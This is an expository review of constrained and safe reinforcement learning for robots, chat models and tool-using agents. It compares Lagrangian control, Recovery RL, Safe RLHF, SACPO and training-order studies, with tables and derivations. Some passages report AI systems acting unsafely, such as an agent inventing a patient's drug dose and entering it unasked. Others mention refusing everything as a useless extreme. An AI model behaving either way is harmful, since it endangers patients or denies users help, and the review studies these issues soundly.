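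Stooke and colleagues reduced the oscillation by making the multiplier respond to the current violation and its trend as well as to the sum. This is called PID control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, went further with a controller that estimates whatever is disturbing the cost and compensates for it. Their controller also starts from the current cost and tightens the limit gradually. They measured how much of training each method spent in violation on a simulated driving task, using four standard reinforcement learning algorithms:

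| Algorithm | Standard multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

Better control helped PPO and TRPO a lot but made little difference to DDPG and TD3 on this task. Even the best combination spent a third of training above the limit.

Recovery RL doesn't have to wait for a multiplier to adjust, because its recovery policy takes over as soon as the estimated risk passes the threshold. But the methods it was compared with used either the standard multiplier update or a fixed penalty schedule, and none used PID control. Some of Recovery RL's advantage may therefore come from a weakness in those multipliers that engineers can partly fix.

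### Successes per violation

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran six simulated tasks: two simple navigation problems, a maze, the same kind of maze seen through a camera, and two tasks in which a gripper had to pull a red block from among others without toppling any. In one of the block tasks, a second arm moved through the workspace. The score was

$$\frac{\text{task successes so far} + 1}{\text{violations so far} + 1}.$$

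By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation, averaged over ten runs per task. In the block tasks, it needed a recovery policy that planned several steps ahead using a learned model of the robot's movements. A simpler recovery network did much worse on those tasks.

The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. Recovery RL scored about 3 times better than the next best method. The only other methods tested on the robot were Lagrangian relaxation and an agent with no constraint, with three runs each, so the test does not show how SQRL or the reward penalty would have done.

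The ratio can exaggerate differences when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 if it has no violations and 50.5 if it has one. Recovery RL almost never violated the constraint in the two simple navigation tasks, so a few collisions would have changed its score there considerably. The ratio can also favour inaction, because a robot that never moves scores 1, while one with 100 successes and 200 violations scores about 0.5. The separate counts are more reassuring, since they show that Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task. It also succeeded about as often as the best rival, or more often, on every task except the block task with the moving arm.

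### Offline data or separate policies?

The ablations used the block task without the moving arm. Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining on offline data, but 1,000 steps of that data worked well, compared with the 20,000 used in the main test. Only 363 of those 20,000 steps were in violating states, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 18 such steps.

The data cannot explain the whole advantage, because all the rivals except the reward penalty used the same pretrained critic, though in a different way from Recovery RL. In a joint method, a large enough reward can outweigh the estimated risk, whereas in Recovery RL no reward can offset an estimate above the threshold. SQRL also blocks risky actions, so Recovery RL's advantage over it suggests that training a policy to escape danger has a benefit beyond filtering actions.

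Even so, the tests do not establish how much of the gain comes from the separate policies and how much from the offline data. Recovery RL made more use of the data than the joint methods did, because it pretrained its recovery policy on the data as well as its critic. The ablations removed the data only from Recovery RL. Removing the data from the joint methods too would show whether separate policies help when there are no examples of accidents to start from.

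The score also leaves out violations in the offline data. On the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 offline steps were in violating states. Human control probably made these collisions less harmful than accidents during free exploration, but the robot still collided.

### A critic for a policy that keeps changing

Reward training cannot overwrite what the critic has learned, because the critic has its own network. But the critic's estimates can still become wrong, because they describe the policy that produced its data, and the danger of an action depends on what the robot does next. If the task policy learns to move faster, a turn that used to be safe may now end in a collision. The new policy may also reach states that the data never covered, where the critic can only extrapolate. SQRL's safety theorem avoids both problems by assuming that the critic is exact and that the practice data cover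 everything the robot encounters later.

Recovery RL deals with this by updating the critic on the actions the robot actually takes. In the block task, turning off these updates hurt performance much less than leaving out pretraining. That task may have had little drift to correct, since the offline data came from a controller that approached the same red block.

The critic did worse on the surgical robot. In the simulated block task without the moving arm, the recovery policy was already in control when at least 95% of violations occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control for any violation, so the critic had missed the danger every time, despite learning throughout the task.

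*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) measures how much a critic's accuracy falls in unfamiliar conditions. Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the share of unsafe runs and the share of safe runs that the critic classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. A standard critic fell from 0.85 to 0.66 on a simulated block task, and from 0.70 to 0.58 on a real robot inserting a USB connector. Shithil and Liu changed the robot's surroundings, for example by moving cables, but not its policy. The results therefore show how fragile a critic can be, but they do not measure drift caused by reward training.

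### A critic that blocks too much

A pretrained critic can also be too pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that if the data include a reckless early policy, a careful step near a ledge can look dangerous because the robot then jumped off. They therefore trained the critic on data from policies that the critic was already restricting, so that safe steps were usually followed by more safe steps. Even so, SQRL was too cautious when a simulated hand had to rotate a cube. It dropped the cube less often than the unconstrained agent but did the task less well.

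Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, found a similar problem in Recovery RL. Its critic estimates what will happen if the current policy continues, and early in training the task policy is incompetent. For example, a learner driver might leave a narrow road half the time, even though an instructor could always steer the car back. A critic based on the learner would rule out that road, so the learner would never get the practice needed to drive it safely. Their method, DEA-RRL, bases the critic on the recovery policy, which acts as the instructor, and blocks an action only if that policy could not avoid a violation afterwards. It also freezes the critic and the recovery policy once task training starts. Freezing the critic makes more sense here than in Recovery RL because the correct predictions no longer depend on the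 task policy, although unfamiliar states remain a problem.

The experiments compared four methods on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The four included SAC, which ignores safety, and WCSAC, a joint Lagrangian method that penalizes the worst cost outcomes.

| | Reward, point robot | Violations in training | Reward, car | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
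| SAC | 12.6 | 12,375 | 16.7 | 14,850 |
| WCSAC | 7.8 | 5,739 | 18.7 | 6,199 |
| Recovery RL | 1.2 | 408 | 1.8 | 1,006 |
| DEA-RRL | 14.1 | 236 | 15.4 | 786 |

Recovery RL was much safer than the joint method during training, but it learned almost nothing useful. With DEA-RRL's critic, the same split between task and recovery policies earned high rewards and had fewer violations. Recovery RL's low rewards here are therefore not an inevitable result of learning safety first.

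The setup may have put Recovery RL at a disadvantage. Half of the two million offline steps came from random actions, and such data make a critic pessimistic. The other half came from training SAC, which violates the constraint thousands of times. But the table leaves out those violations, and WCSAC had no such data to learn from. On a real robot, collecting the data this way could do more damage than the safer training prevents.

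*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes another difficulty with separate policies. The robot may get stuck because the task policy keeps moving it toward a boundary while the recovery policy keeps moving it away. The paper also argues that joint methods rarely reach zero cost, even after training has converged.

### Newer systems on real robots

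Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, start with a robot that has learned the task from demonstrations and use reinforcement learning to improve it. Their system, FARL, replaces the safety critic with a world model, a network that predicts the next few steps and whether they will include a failure. If the predicted risk is too high, a recovery policy takes over. The world model and recovery policy stay fixed during task training because failure data are scarce. This could leave them poorly matched to the robot's later mistakes, so the researchers collected simulated failures likely to resemble those mistakes by adding noise to the starting policy.

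In simulation, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than the same training without protection. On a real robot arm, which pushed fragile objects and kicked a ball, it reduced failures by 73.1% over 50 training episodes per task. People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task guiding the robot by remote control to collect the data. Replacing the world model with Recovery RL's type of critic increased failures in all four simulated tasks, by 14% to 92%.

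Li and colleagues also report an 11.3% improvement in performance on the real robot, which matches FARL's average gain over its own starting policy. By the same calculation, the unprotected method gained 15%, though it started from lower scores and finished below FARL in two of the three tasks. The results support the claim that a robot can still learn while protected, but they don't show that protection made it learn faster.

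FARL's evidence against joint methods is limited to reward. In simulation, three joint methods, including a Lagrangian version of PPO, earned far less reward than FARL when they trained the same starting policy. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods moved the policy too far from what it had learned from demonstrations. They don't report failure counts for the joint methods, and the 43.6% and 73.1% reductions are relative to a method with no protection.

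Shithil and Liu do report such counts. Their system, SEVI, switches to the recovery policy when the estimated risk is high or when the critic has too little evidence to evaluate an action. The table gives unsafe events during training. The joint method adds a violation penalty to the reward, and the standard critic uses the same recovery policy as SEVI.

| | Simulated blocks | Simulated nut | Real USB insertion |
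|---|---|---|---|
| Joint method with penalty | 281 | 410 | 37 |
| Recovery with a standard critic | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI | 154 | 310 | 15 |

With a standard critic, handing over control reduced unsafe events by 22% and 13% in simulation. On the real robot, the difference was only two events, well within the variation between runs. Recovery with a standard critic reached a final success rate of 68% on the robot, similar to the joint method's 70%, while SEVI reached 83%. These results are much less favourable to separate policies than those in the original Recovery RL study, and they suggest that the benefit depends heavily on whether the critic can detect when its estimates are unreliable.

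## Helpful and harmless chat models: Safe RLHF against stepwise alignment

Recovery RL keeps a robot's knowledge of danger in a separate network. In a chat model, the same weights produce both useful answers and refusals. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, and the most complete answer to someone asking how to become a serial killer is also the most harmful one. Safe RLHF trains a model for both goals at once, while SACPO trains it for one and then the other. Researchers have applied both methods to the same starting model and the same data.

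### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank each pair of answers to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The annotators also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or financial crime. Judging the two qualities separately made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

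The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The safety labels set the cost model's zero point, so harmful answers tend to score above zero and safe ones below.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. The limit was zero in the first round of training and −3 after that, which leaves some margin.

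The policy and the Lagrange multiplier then change together, as in the joint methods for robots. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy, and the multiplier moves according to

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and a moving average of recent costs stands in for $J_C(\pi)$. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier sluggish. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 0.08 in one update. A multiplier of 0.1 rises by about 0.0008. If λ has shrunk while the model was behaving well, the penalty will be slow to return when the model starts to misbehave.

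Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and ran three rounds of training with fresh annotations each time. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that worked. Annotators judged 53% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. When people compared the models' answers, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons.

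The gains on both goals are large, though part of them must come from two extra rounds of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

### Stepwise alignment

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) proposed SACPO, a simpler alternative to Safe RLHF, in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. SACPO trains the model for helpfulness and then for safety, or in the reverse order, using DPO or a similar method. It needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier that changes during training. Wachi and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the final policy is the same as the one joint training would find.

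The proof is short. For a given prompt, the reward stage maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Define

$$\pi_1(y) = \frac{1}{Z_1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z_1$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z_1 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_1)$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi_1$, so $\pi_1$ is the best policy. Reward training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

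The safety stage starts from $\pi_1$ and penalizes movement away from $\pi_1$, not from the original model. It minimizes λ times cost, so by the same argument it multiplies each probability by $e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$:

$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\lambda c(y))/\beta}.$$

The last expression is exactly the optimum of the joint objective $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The factors can be multiplied in either order, so putting the safety stage first would give the same result. The argument depends on the KL penalty, because other ways of measuring distance do not turn a sum of scores into a product of factors.

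In practice, the second stage of SACPO runs DPO with β/λ in place of β, because the safety data contain rankings by safety, not by λ times safety. A small β/λ therefore means strong safety training.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can refuse a request, give a safe and fairly useful answer, or give a harmful answer that is even more useful. The reference model assigns these responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their costs are 0, 0 and 2. Let β be 1 and the limit on average cost be 0.1, which allows the harmful answer at most 5% of the time.

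A developer who trains for safety first looks for the λ that just meets the limit on the reference model:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2\,e^{-2\lambda}}{0.8 + 0.2\,e^{-2\lambda}} = 0.1, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda \approx 0.78.$$

The reward stage then multiplies the three probabilities by 1, $e$ and $e^2$, which favours the harmful answer most.

| Training | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Average cost |
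|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reward only | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Safety only, λ = 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both, λ = 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Safety only, λ = 1.53 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Both, λ = 1.53 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The rows marked "both" hold for either order of training. With λ = 0.78, the model passes its safety test after the first stage but ends with nearly four times the permitted cost. To finish at the limit, λ has to be about 1.53. At that value, the safety stage lowers the cost to 0.02, which would look needlessly strict to anyone who tested the model then.

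The order of the stages therefore does no harm if the developer takes the reward into account when choosing λ. Certifying the model first and then freezing λ fails, because the reward stage then changes the certified model. The rover did not have this problem because it could never enter an uncertified cell. The equivalent for a chat model would be to give the harmful answer a probability of exactly zero, which no amount of reward could raise. In the example, that lowers the average reward from 0.69 to 0.62.

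The formula also implies that a fixed λ with the right value works as well as one that changes during training. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. As expected, high weights sacrificed helpfulness and low ones sacrificed harmlessness. But weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF. Perhaps the best weight lay between the values tested, or PPO stopped before reaching the optimum, so the path it took during training affected the result.

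### What breaks the equivalence

The easiest condition to violate is that a reward stage that comes second must penalize distance from the safety-trained model. If it penalizes distance from the original model instead, its optimum is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}e^{r/\beta}$, which doesn't depend on the safety stage, and the average cost in the example returns to 1.06. The choice of reference model also matters in joint training. Safe RLHF uses the result of each round as the reference model for the next, so if the reward and cost scores stayed the same, three full rounds would have the effect of one round with a third of the penalty.

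The derivation also assumes that the reward and cost of every answer can be determined from the training data. But DPO learns only from the answer pairs in that data. If the reward stage makes an answer common and no safety pair resembles it, the safety stage has no data to correct it.

Real training also doesn't reach the optimum. Each stage runs for only a few passes over the data, and each gradient step changes weights that also affect other prompts. The ideal second stage rescales the first stage's probabilities and leaves everything else intact, but a gradient step doesn't guarantee this. Finally, the formula assumes the model can give any answer any probability, separately for each prompt. A model of limited size may be unable to represent the product policy, and the compromise that training reaches can then depend on which goal came last.

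### SACPO's error bounds

Wachi and colleagues bound the damage from incomplete data and a wrong multiplier. They score safety with a function $g$, where higher is safer, and require its average $G(\pi)$ to be at least $b$. Let $U_r$ and $U_g$ measure how poorly the reward and safety data cover an answer, let $\lambda^*$ be the right multiplier and $\hat\lambda$ the one the developer used, and define

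$$\Gamma = \alpha\,(U_r + \lambda^* U_g) + |\lambda^* - \hat\lambda|\,B.$$

Here $\alpha$ depends on the desired confidence and $B$ bounds the size of the scores. If the final policy $\hat\pi$ passes the safety test according to the estimated scores, its true violation is at most

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[U_g\,e^{2\Gamma/\beta}\right].$$

With $R$ as the reward minus the KL penalty, the loss relative to the best safe policy $\pi^*$ is at most

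$$-\lambda^* b + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[(\alpha U_r + \hat\lambda B)\,e^{2\Gamma/\beta}\right] + \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[e^{\Gamma/\beta}\right].$$

The exponentials make both bounds very loose. With β = 0.1, an error Γ of 0.1 multiplies the violation bound by about 7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies it by about 22,000. The violation bound shrinks to zero as the safety data improve, but the reward bound permits a loss of $\lambda^*(B-b)$ even with perfect data and the right multiplier.

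Both theorems assume that reward and safety are linear functions of known features. They also assume that $\hat\pi$ is the exact optimum for the estimated scores, so they don't cover imperfect optimization or limited model capacity, which are the most likely reasons for a second stage to damage the results of the first.

### The experiments

Wachi and colleagues trained the same Alpaca-7B model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons that grew out of the Safe RLHF project. They then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers kept the two sets separate because GPT-4 tended to rate safe models' helpfulness on dangerous prompts higher than people did.

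The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against the starting model, which therefore scores 50%. The Safe RLHF model is from the first round, which used the same data.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO, safety only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness, then safety (β/λ = 0.025) | 68.5% | 80.5% |
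| Helpfulness, then safety (β/λ = 0.01) | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety, then helpfulness (same two penalties as the row above) | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| Merged model | 76.4% | 76.8% |

SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO on the safety data alone also beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness and matched it on helpfulness, despite having no helpfulness training. Most of SACPO's advantage therefore probably comes from replacing PPO and its learned scores with DPO, not from training in stages. A fair test of the order would compare SACPO with DPO trained jointly on both goals, but the study didn't include that comparison.

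The choice of algorithm also mattered within SACPO. KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, worked well for the helpfulness stage. But when it was used for the safety stage after DPO, harmlessness stayed between 45% and 53%, about the same as the starting model's.

The two runs that used a penalty of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety give the closest comparison of the two orders. (The last safety-first row of the published results repeats the label of the row before it, and this comparison assumes that it is the missing 0.1 setting.) Training for safety first did better by 4.5 points on helpfulness and 1.4 on harmlessness. With so few prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the result is consistent with the theory that order makes no difference. The paper reports much smaller deviations because it measures them across three GPT-4 judgments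 of the same answers.

Constraint drift was small in the safety-first run, where harmlessness went from 81.1% after the safety stage to 80.7% after the helpfulness stage. When Wachi and colleagues cut the penalty in the helpfulness stage to 0.01, harmlessness fell to 69.6% and helpfulness to 42.8%, below the untrained starting point. In the ideal case, stronger helpfulness training can't make a model less helpful. The researchers suspect that limited model capacity or optimization error in DPO caused the drop, but they have no firm explanation.

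### Merging instead of retraining

SACPO doesn't set λ automatically, and testing many values means repeating the safety stage for each one. A variant called P-SACPO runs that stage once with a deliberately large multiplier $\bar\lambda$. It then averages the weights of the resulting model with those of the model before that stage, giving the safer model a share $q$.

If log-probabilities changed in proportion to the weights, the average would be exactly the policy for $\lambda = q\bar\lambda$. In the three-answer example, a developer could train with $\bar\lambda = 2$ and reach $\lambda = 1.53$ by setting $q$ to about 0.77. Real networks follow this rule only roughly, but the merged model in the table, with $q = 0.75$, still has the best balance of the two goals.

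Merging a helpfulness-only model with a safety-only model works less well than P-SACPO. The safest merge of this kind scored 69.4% and 69.0%. It probably does worse because averaging two separately trained models dilutes both the helpfulness training and the safety training, while P-SACPO starts from two models that both have the full helpfulness training. P-SACPO is the study's best practical argument for staging, since the developer can adjust the balance after training with almost no extra effort.

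### Finding the multiplier

These are results from 2024 on models with about 7 billion parameters. Much of the work since then concerns how to find λ.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, compute it before training begins. They use the fact that the right multiplier minimizes

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\lambda(c(y)-d))/\beta},$$

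averaged over prompts. This takes only the scores of answers sampled from the reference model. In the three-answer example, $D$ is lowest at λ ≈ 1.53, so the developer could find the right value without training anything. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Alpaca-7B, found λ, and trained the model once on pairs ranked by the combined score. The safety gains they had predicted from the samples matched the trained models well. With GPT-4 as the judge, their method had a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the other methods they tested, including first-round Safe RLHF and single-goal DPO.

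In their bounds, losses grow in proportion to errors in the reward and safety scores, without the exponential terms in SACPO's bounds. But the samples have to include the answers that training will make common. Suppose the reference model gives a certain harmful answer once in a thousand tries. A sample of 128 will miss it 88% of the time. If β is 0.1 and the answer's reward is one point above the rest, reward training multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the model then gives that answer 96% of the time.

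Another objection, from Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, is that the theory behind the one-shot method assumes the best policy also satisfies the constraint under the estimated costs, which is hard to verify. They also object that SACPO needs the right λ in advance. Their method trains for reward with DPO, then repeats the safety stage several times, adjusting λ between repetitions. It is staged, but it sets λ after the reward stage, as the three-answer example requires. In their tests it beat SACPO and matched P-SACPO, which has no theoretical guarantee. It also needs less memory than Safe RLHF because it trains two models instead of three.

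Other designs avoid the question of order. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, finds pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reverses those preferences, and runs DPO once. Du and colleagues found SafeDPO much weaker than their own method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also reduces the problem to a search for λ, but applies the combined score while the model is answering instead of using it in training.

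*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also improves joint training by changing the policy and multiplier updates so that the final policy converges instead of oscillating. The paper demonstrates this on a toy problem with one prompt and two answers.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compared Safe RLHF with PbCRL, a newer joint method, and with PPO trained on reward alone. Win rates are again measured against the starting model.

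| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

Oddly, the two methods with a constraint earned more reward than the one without. A constraint can't improve the best achievable value of reward minus the KL penalty, so either the reward-only run stopped short of its optimum or the constrained runs moved further from the reference model. The paper attributes the result to a positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in this task, which would mean the cost term pushes the model partly in the same direction as the reward. If so, the two goals conflict less on this benchmark than the serial-killer example suggests, and the benchmark is an easy test of any method for balancing them.

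### Why a later stage can forget

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove a result that seems to contradict SACPO's. They study DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning. For some datasets, the final model stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two goals, however long each stage runs and however the developer weights them.

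The two results are compatible because their second stages differ. In SACPO, a KL penalty keeps the second stage's model close to the first stage's, and only this penalty preserves the earlier training. Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, so its objective doesn't reward keeping what the model learned from DPO. In the three-answer example, a reward stage with no penalty would end up giving the harmful answer every time, however strict the safety stage before it was. Fernando and colleagues argue that even a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting when the two stages use different kinds of prompts, though their theorem doesn't cover that case.

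They propose a form of joint training that uses few computing resources. Computing both objectives at every step takes a lot of memory, so ALRIGHT picks one at random each time, with probabilities that reflect the desired balance. A variant, MAXRIGHT, adapts the choice as training proceeds. Compared with sequential training on Llama-3-8B, the two methods raised the win rate on preference data by up to 31% and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 3%.

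The most direct test of order for helpfulness and harmlessness is more recent. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the two goals in both orders, using PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset from Anthropic. Their accuracy measure is the share of test pairs on which training moved the model toward the preferred answer, so no change scores 50%. These are the scores after both stages:

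| Data and order | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness first | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness first | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness first | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness first | 58.7% | 95.9% |

Bhandari and colleagues used the same β in both stages and took the first stage's model as the reference for the second. Under ideal conditions, training for helpfulness or harmlessness first would therefore produce identical models, and in practice the scores differed by at most 2.4 points. Training for harmlessness first scored slightly higher on both goals and both datasets, as training for safety first did in SACPO's closest comparison. The gaps are too small, and the training runs too few, to recommend one order over the other.

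The second stage weakened the results of the first in most of these runs. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness fell from 66.1% to 55.4% after harmlessness training, and harmlessness fell from 67.0% to 61.4% after helpfulness training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmlessness signal is much stronger, harmlessness stayed at about 96%. Some of this loss comes from conflict between the two goals rather than from forgetting. When goals conflict, the best compromise scores lower on each than a model trained for that goal alone, so joint training would lower the scores too. The study has no jointly trained model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss was avoidable.

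Bhandari and colleagues measured the angle between the second stage's updates and those for the earlier goal, and found it close to 90 degrees in every run. If the second stage were directly undoing the first, the two sets of updates would point in roughly opposite directions. The changes look more like drift that occurs when training no longer reinforces the earlier goal, although the measurement covers only the small set of added weights that they trained.

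The order of training seems to matter more when the stage paired with safety training teaches a task. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety degraded more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. This may be because ordinary task training usually doesn't penalize the model for moving away from its earlier version. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used DPO in both stages and found that safety gains survived later helpfulness training, even in models that use tools.

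## Tool-using agents: the same data trained in different orders

An agent that can change medical records or delete files can do harm even when nobody asks it to. Suppose a user tells it to raise a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't say by how much. The agent should ask or look for guidance, because guessing is dangerous and refusing doesn't help. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Benjamin Plaut studies this kind of safety by training the same models for safety first, for helpfulness first, and for both at once. This makes the study an unusually direct test of how training order matters.

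### The tasks and the data

ToolEmu is a set of 144 simulated tasks for tool-using agents. One language model acts as the agent and another generates the output of each tool. An evaluator model then gives the run separate scores for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. In the original helpfulness instructions, the evaluator was largely told to judge whether the agent had completed the task safely, so Plaut removed every reference to safety from them.

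In the dosage task, Qwen 2.5 7B made up a new dose and entered it in the patient's record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. All 19 open-weight models in the study tended to act at the first opportunity, including the four that Plaut went on to train, even though their developers had already given those four safety training. Plaut therefore had to make the four models safe before testing whether the safety would last.

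The training data came from 27 language models that each attempted every task. Plaut paired runs of the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points, and used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 to prefer the better run. Plaut trained each model in five separate ways: on safety only, on helpfulness only, on safety then helpfulness, on helpfulness then safety, and on both together. When there were two stages, the second used the model produced by the first as its reference model. Plaut repeated all the training with β at 0.05 and at 0.1, where the lower value lets a model move further from its reference.

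Plaut trained each model on 72 tasks, tested it on the other 72, and repeated this with three random splits. Two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored the training data separately. If a model was trained on one evaluator's scores, the other evaluator scored its test, so the model could not do well merely by learning one evaluator's quirks.

### How much of each goal survived

Plaut measures how much of the safety gain remains after helpfulness training with

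$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ and $H$ stand for training on safety alone and helpfulness alone, and $S,H$ for safety followed by helpfulness. With β at 0.05, Phi 4 scored 2.66 for safety after safety training, 1.55 after helpfulness training, and 2.39 after safety and then helpfulness. Its persistence is (2.39 − 1.55)/(2.66 − 1.55) = 0.76, so about three quarters of the gain survived. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had wiped out the gain. Helpfulness persistence uses the same formula with the two goals swapped.

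On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted at both settings of β. Helpfulness persistence was 0.11 at β = 0.05 and 0.04 at β = 0.1, and neither is clearly different from zero.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model can't alone explain why safety survived later helpfulness training while the helpfulness advantage mostly didn't survive later safety training. The penalty did hold the second stage close to the safety-trained model, but Plaut notes that safety training faced the same penalty and still changed the models much more. When safety training came second, the penalty pulled each model toward its helpfulness-trained version, yet almost none of the helpfulness advantage remained. The penalty could still have contributed, because a given penalty holds back a weak training signal more than a strong one.

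### Both orders end in nearly the same place

Persistence compares each two-stage model with models trained on one goal, but a developer choosing an order would want to compare the two finished models with each other. The table averages the published scores over the four models and both evaluators.

| Training | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 | Safety, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
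| None | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 | 2.21 | 1.46 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 | 1.69 | 2.18 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 | 1.83 | 2.05 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.97 |

The two orders' scores differed by at most 0.13 points on a 3-point scale. With β at 0.05, training for safety first did slightly better on both goals. With β at 0.1, it did better on helpfulness and worse on safety. Differences this small are roughly what the SACPO proof predicts when each stage penalizes distance from the previous stage's model.

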